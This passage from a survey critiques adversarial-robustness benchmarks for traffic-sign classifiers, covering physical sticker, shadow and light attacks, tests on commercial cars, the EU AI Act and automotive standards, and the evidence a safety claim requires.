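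Several of these lists have no traffic signs, including the nine datasets in *Adversarial Defense in Vision-Language Models* (2026), an overview, and the 16 in *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (2025). The nine include satellite images, textures, pets, cars and aircraft, and the 16 add medical images. The perturbation budgets are also small, often 1/255, so even a good result on signs would not be comparable with GTSRB scores at 8/255.

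*Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* (2026) uses GTSRB for adversarial training but does not test on it. The defence, ZePAD, protects encoders, which are networks that turn an image into features for a separate classifier. With an encoder pretrained on CIFAR-10 and adversarial training on GTSRB, ZePAD raised clean accuracy over the baseline by an average of 21.7 points on CIFAR-10 and 23.8 on a set of animal pictures. With adversarial training on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy averaged about 73% on STL-10. Adversarial training on road signs can therefore be useful for photographs of animals, but evaluating a road-sign system requires evidence of transfer from other images to signs.

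### When an explanation carries over

An explanation can fail on a new dataset, even if the original experiment was sound, because it depends on a condition that the new dataset doesn't meet. Schmidt and colleagues' thresholding layer made networks much more robust on MNIST, as their theory predicted, but made no significant difference on CIFAR-10. The theory was about nearly binary images, which CIFAR-10 photographs are not. Similarly, Chen and Zhao's wider spacing between classes protected their classifier on images of digits but not on images of signs, where an attack on one attribute also corrupted the others.

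Checking the condition an effect depends on is more useful than counting the datasets where the effect has appeared. Agreement between CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a smaller version of ImageNet is weaker evidence than it seems, because the three have so much in common. An explanation is better supported when it correctly predicts the result on a dataset that differs in the relevant way.

The binarised networks offer an easy test of this kind. GTSRB has on average about 900 training images per class, many of them frames of the same sign. That is fewer than the 1,200 per class at which the binarised network was more robust than the full-precision one on ten-class ImageNet. If the number of images per class is what matters, ordinary training on GTSRB should also produce binarised networks that are more robust than full-precision ones. If they are less robust, as on CIFAR-10, the explanation is incomplete,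 perhaps because signs vary so little within a class that a few hundred images are enough.

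## What a safety claim about road signs needs from a benchmark

Carrying a robustness score from a dataset to a car takes more assumptions than carrying it from one dataset to another. Suppose a developer argues that a model is robust on GTSRB and will therefore read road signs safely under attack. The argument needs six premises:

1. Real attackers face the limits that the benchmark assumes.
2. The perturbation budget means the same thing on the road as in the test.
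3. The test images resemble those the car's camera will supply.
4. The test has the right classes and counts confusions between them in a way that reflects their cost.
5. The attack in the test was strong enough to find the model's weaknesses.
6. The classifier's errors are the car's errors.

If one of these premises is false, the score doesn't support the conclusion, though the conclusion may still be true. The last premise can be false in a way that makes the car safer than the score suggests, because a car can sometimes recover from its classifier's mistakes.

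### Stickers, shadows and light

Benchmark attacks usually change every pixel slightly, but someone with a printer can change a small part of a sign as much as they like. Wu and colleagues tested whether protection against the first kind of attack helps against the second. They used simulated stickers on 40 US stop signs to attack their best ℓ∞-trained network, which had 86.8% robust accuracy at 8/255. The sticker positions came from RP2, a 2018 attack that uses printed patterns.

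| Network | No stickers | Stickers, 10 attack steps | Stickers, 1,000 attack steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 100% | 42.5% | 25% |
| ℓ∞ adversarial training | 97.5% | 57.5% | 42.5% |
| Randomised smoothing | 100% | 70% | 62.5% |
| Training on adversarial rectangles | 100% | 92% | 90.5% |

Randomised smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes the most common answer. The network in the last row trained on images with an adversarial rectangle covering about 5% of the picture. It did far better against stickers, but its accuracy on unaltered signs of all 16 classes was 92.5%, compared with 98.7% for ordinary training. With only 40 stop signs, the figures near 50% have a margin of error of about 15 points, but the gap between the two kinds of adversarial training is much larger.

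In the benchmark's favor, ℓ∞ training did raise accuracy from 25% to 42.5%. When the attacker used one patch design for many sign images, with patches covering 5% of the image, it also raised accuracy from 75.9% to 86.9%. On photographs of faces, however, the same kind of training lowered accuracy against 5% patches from 80.7% to 48.3%. Whether robustness to faint noise carries over to patches therefore also depends on the dataset.

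Attackers can also use shadows and light. *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and Pesé, 2026) compared ten defences against simulated shadows, simulated light and RP2 patches on GTSRB and the US dataset LISA. Nine were existing methods, and each lowered accuracy for at least one combination of attack, network and dataset. For example, JPEG compression raised a ResNet-18's accuracy against patches on GTSRB by 8.7 points but lowered it against shadows by 11.8 points.

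The tenth method, LAMDA, was the paper's own. During training, it pulls the network's features for each sign towards a written description of that sign, such as "red sign with white bar". It improved accuracy against all three attacks with every network, by 1 to 13 points, but accuracy against light attacks on LISA was still only 45% to 55%. The comparison left out adversarial training, so it can't show whether LAMDA is better than the most common defence. Reported clean accuracy on GTSRB with LAMDA was 99.99% for all four networks, or about one error in the whole official test set, which is surprising enough to need replication.

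### What a budget means on a physical sign

A budget of 8/255 limits changes to a picture that the camera has already taken. A physical attacker changes the sign itself, and the lighting, camera settings and distance then determine how much the pixels change. A shadow that lowers a pixel value from 200 to 100 changes it by more than twelve times the budget, yet drivers routinely read shaded signs.

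Patch sizes are also hard to compare because papers measure them differently. Rao and colleagues gave theirs as a share of the image (6.25%), while MohajerAnsari and colleagues gave theirs as a share of the sign (about 19%). If a sign fills half of the image, a patch covering 6.25% of the image covers 12.5% of the sign. A patch also covers more pixels as the car approaches. A 10 cm sticker on a 60 cm sign is five pixels wide when the sign is 30 pixels wide, and ten pixels wide when the car is half as far away.

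Making small changes to every pixel, limited by ε, is arguably a convenient stress test rather than an attempt to imitate vandalism. That makes ε useful for comparing models, but a model with 58% robust accuracy won't necessarily read 58% of attacked signs correctly.

Tests with printed attacks avoid some of these problems, but most have been small and done at close range. In *The Outline of Deception*, Ji, Hu and colleagues (2025) printed signs with adversarial patterns around the edges on A4 paper and photographed them in daylight from 0.5, 1 and 1.5 metres, straight on and from 15 degrees to either side. The attack succeeded on 78.3% of the photographs against the network it was designed for. The success rate fell with distance but varied little with angle. The networks classified all the unaltered prints correctly, so the patterns caused the errors.

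MohajerAnsari and colleagues attached printed bars to a real 35 mph speed limit sign and photographed it from 0.76, 2.03, 2.92 and 4.58 metres. Across these distances, four ordinary networks got 6 of 16 answers right, and the same networks trained with LAMDA got 12. All the answers concern one sign, so this is weak evidence about other signs.

These distances cover very little of a real approach. A car at 50 km/h travels 4.58 metres in a third of a second. The A4 signs are smaller than real ones, which makes them look farther away, but a 21 cm print at 1.5 metres still looks about the same size as a 60 cm sign at only 4.3 metres.

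### The pictures a camera will supply

GTSRB covers only German roads. Zhao, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving*, built a much broader dataset called TS-1M, with about 1.27 million images in 454 classes from many countries. About a fifth to a quarter of the images are altered copies of others. The researchers tested 19 networks on it without any attacks. These are the results for three of them. For the last four rows, they retrained each network without any images from the country in question:

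| Test images | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXt | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 92.6% | 94.3% | 95.3% |
| Smaller than 30×30 pixels | 87.7% | 90.9% | 93.1% |
| Classes with fewer than 40 test images | 83.8% | 87.8% | 92.9% |
| Germany (GTSRB) | 94.9% | 94.4% | 94.3% |
| Poland | 84.6% | 86.2% | 97.2% |
| Slovenia | 85.0% | 93.0% | 94.4% |
| United States | 90.7% | 95.2% | 95.5% |

Testing only on German signs would slightly favor ResNet-50 over CLIP, although ResNet-50 is more than 12 points worse on Polish signs. CLIP may have seen Polish signs in its original training on web images, since the researchers removed them only from the later sign training. That would explain some of CLIP's lead, but the German test would still be just as poor a predictor of the Polish result.

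The values in the first three rows may be slightly too high because the split between training and test data apparently doesn't keep different video frames of the same physical sign together, though it does keep altered copies of an image together.

These accuracies were measured without attacks, but they limit how high robust accuracy can be. A ResNet-50 with 83.8% clean accuracy on rare signs can't have 90% robust accuracy on them. Robust accuracy may well fall further than clean accuracy, as it did for robust models on many shifted images in OODRobustBench. Nobody has yet published a comparable test of robust sign models across countries.

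Zhao and colleagues also drove a test vehicle along 1.4 km of university roads and placed 34 recognised signs on a map. They report no accuracy figure, so the drive demonstrates a use of the system but doesn't measure its reliability.

### Classes and the cost of confusing them

A GTSRB classifier must give every picture one of 43 labels. None of them means "no sign," so the benchmark can't measure how often a car would miss a real sign or detect one that isn't there.

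Robust accuracy also treats all mistakes as equally bad. Let *c*(*y*, *ŷ*) be the harm from reading sign *y* as sign *ŷ*, with no harm for a correct answer. The expected harm under the worst permitted attack is

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} c\big(y, f(x+\delta)\big)\right]$$

Robust error counts every mistake equally, regardless of how much harm it could cause. Two networks that each fail on 100 of 1,000 signs have the same robust accuracy. But if one reads speed limits of 100 as 80 and the other reads stop signs as priority signs, the second is far more dangerous. Most attacks stop at the first wrong label they reach, so finding the most harmful mistake requires attacks aimed at particular labels.

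A report can state how often the attack made the classifier mistake each class of sign for each other class, and leave readers to decide how serious each mistake is. Nobody can settle that in advance, since missing a stop sign may be harmless at an empty junction and fatal at a busy one.

Rare signs raise a further problem. Balanced robust accuracy stops common signs from hiding failures on rare ones, but it can't make up for a lack of test signs. A GTSRB class with seven physical signs in the training set has only about two in the test set. If a network makes no errors on *n* independent signs, the highest failure rate still consistent with that result at 95% confidence is

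$$1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

where the approximation is good for large *n*. For two signs the limit is 78%. Even a perfect score on all 421 physical signs in the GTSRB test set would rule out only failure rates above about 0.7%, and only for signs and conditions like those in the test.

### How hard the attacker tried

Physical attacks, like digital ones, can be too weak. The ℓ∞-trained network of Wu and colleagues classified 57.5% of the stickered stop signs correctly when the attack used 10 steps, but only 42.5% when it used 1,000.

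An attack's success also depends on what the attacker knows about the network. The printed signs made by Ji and colleagues fooled the network they were designed for 78.3% of the time, but fooled three other networks only 43% to 52% of the time. MohajerAnsari and colleagues designed all their attacks against two fixed networks, then tested the defended networks on those attacks. They leave tests against attackers with direct access to the defended network for future work, so the reported scores are probably higher than LAMDA would get against such an attacker.

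Manufacturers keep their networks secret, so it may be more realistic to assume that an attacker has no access to them. This assumption is reasonable for some claims, as long as the report states it. Secrecy is less safe as a permanent defence, because an attacker can buy the car, try several designs and keep whichever works.

### From a misread frame to a misread sign

A car sees a sign in many video frames, and it may need to read the sign correctly in only one of them. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) tested how much this matters in commercial cars. The researchers reproduced three published attacks that hide a sign from a detector (RP2, SIB and FTE) and tested them on four car models from 2023 and 2024. They designed stickers for the signs using two publicly available types of network, then drove each car past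 the altered signs. An attack counted as successful if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it.

The tests covered 30 combinations of attack, network type, car and sign, with three runs of each. The attack failed every time in 28 combinations and succeeded every time in the other two, both of which involved stop signs and the same car. The overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers when attacks designed for one academic network were tried on others.

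Success against academic networks didn't predict which attacks would work on the cars. FTE had the highest published transfer rate, 89.8%, but failed against all four cars. RP2 had the lowest, 18.9%, but was one of the two attacks that succeeded.

Wang and colleagues suggest that a major reason is the cars' memory. They showed each parked car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still remembered the sign every time. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to work at every moment when the car could detect it. To make a car display a fake sign, it has to work only once. If the approach contains *m* such moments, and the attack succeeds at moment *i* with probability *f*ᵢ, then

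$$P(\text{sign stays hidden}) = \prod_{i=1}^{m} f_i \qquad\qquad P(\text{fake sign appears}) = 1-\prod_{i=1}^{m}(1-f_i)$$

If an attack has an independent 50% chance of succeeding at each of five moments, it has about a 3% chance of hiding a real sign at all five and about a 97% chance of making a fake sign appear at least once.

Most earlier studies averaged attack success over frames or distances. The next table gives success rates for printed attacks on stop signs against the networks they were designed to fool. The last row gives the result of the first formula, averaged over speeds of 25 to 35 mph and several assumptions about how quickly a car memorises a sign.

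| Distance from the sign | RP2 | SIB | FTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 m | 41.8% | 84.6% | 88.9% |
| 5–10 m | 10.0% | 56.6% | 57.1% |
| 10–15 m | 23.8% | 82.0% | 13.6% |
| 15–20 m | 65.4% | 99.2% | 3.1% |
| 20–25 m | 99.9% | 100% | 47.8% |
| 25–30 m | 100% | 100% | 74.5% |
| Average | 56.8% | 87.1% | 47.5% |
| Whole approach | 6.6% | 45.1% | 5.2% |

RP2 hides the sign almost perfectly beyond 20 metres, but the detector usually finds it between 5 and 15 metres, which is enough for a car that remembers the signs it has detected. Ji and colleagues found that their attack, which makes a classifier choose the wrong sign, got weaker with distance, whereas RP2 and SIB, which stop a detector from finding any sign, were strongest at long range.

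The formula assumes that an attack's success at one moment is independent of its success at the next. Frames from a real approach share the same sticker and light, so successes probably cluster. If an attack worked throughout half of all approaches and never in the other half, it would hide the sign 50% of the time rather than 3%. The figure in the last row may therefore be too low.

The car tests also support the memory explanation less than the calculation does. The one car without lasting memory resisted all six attacks on its stop-sign recognition, and the car that two attacks fooled had memory, so memory can't be the whole reason. The cars' networks may differ too much from the public ones, but Wang and colleagues couldn't inspect them.

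The 6.7% figure also understates the risk from a persistent attacker. If one successful attack is enough, as in AutoAttack, one of the five combinations of car and sign type was vulnerable, because two of the six designs worked every time against that car's stop-sign recognition. An attack that failed in all three runs is still consistent with a true success rate of up to 63%. All the runs took place at 5 mph on a sunny rooftop car park.

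An earlier report, *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019), describes altered speed limit signs, made without access to the system's network, that consistently fooled one commercial system in real driving conditions. This result and the two successes of Wang and colleagues prove that attacks on commercial systems are possible, but neither study can show how common such weaknesses are across all cars.

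Memory might also make some attacks worse. In tests on academic networks that the attacker had no access to, SIB hid a real sign for a whole approach an estimated 12.4% of the time but produced a fake one 64.2% of the time. Wang and colleagues didn't try fake signs on the cars. A developer who claims that memory makes up for a classifier's errors would need to test both hidden and fake signs.

### What the law and the standards ask for

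Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. According to the summary on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, providers must state accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use and take measures against attacks, including adversarial examples. The legal text, which activemind.legal reproduces, requires these measures "where appropriate".

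Article 15 of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks, but it doesn't specify a dataset, a norm, a perturbation budget or a minimum score. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in these provisions. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15* page, the article applies from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I.

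Article 15 doesn't apply directly to most cars, though. The Act leaves vehicles that need EU type approval to vehicle law, and requires the Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account when it makes new rules under that law.

The main international standards for road vehicles mostly regulate how manufacturers work. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, sets out how manufacturers should set safety requirements for AI components in road vehicles, manage their data and argue from evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken but the system isn't good enough for the situation, as when a camera can't read a sign in low sun. ISO/SAE 21434 covers cybersecurity risks. None of them prescribes a traffic-sign dataset or a minimum robust accuracy, so a high GTSRB score can support a safety argument but can't establish compliance by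 itself.

### What a report should disclose

Anyone who wants to use a benchmark result in a safety claim needs to be able to check each premise. A report should therefore give:

- what the attacker could change, what they knew about the system and how many designs they could try;
- results at several attack sizes, in physical units for printed attacks, with a check that people could still read the signs;
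- the number of separate physical signs in the training and test sets, how the researchers split them, and the countries, lighting and image sizes they cover;
- results for each class, including which signs the attack turned into which others, how often the system missed a sign and how often it detected a fake one;
- the number of attack steps and restarts, whether the attack took the defence into account, and the worst result over all attacks;
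- results for whole approaches with the software version that drivers will use, at stated speeds, distances and angles.

Suppose a manufacturer drove a car past 300 different German speed limit signs in daylight at 50 km/h. Each sign carried a printed patch covering up to 10% of its surface, made by someone with full access to the car's sign-recognition network, and the car displayed the right limit every time. The manufacturer could then claim with 95% confidence that such patches cause errors on fewer than about 1% of similar signs in similar conditions. The result would not support a claim about stop signs, night driving or Polish roads.
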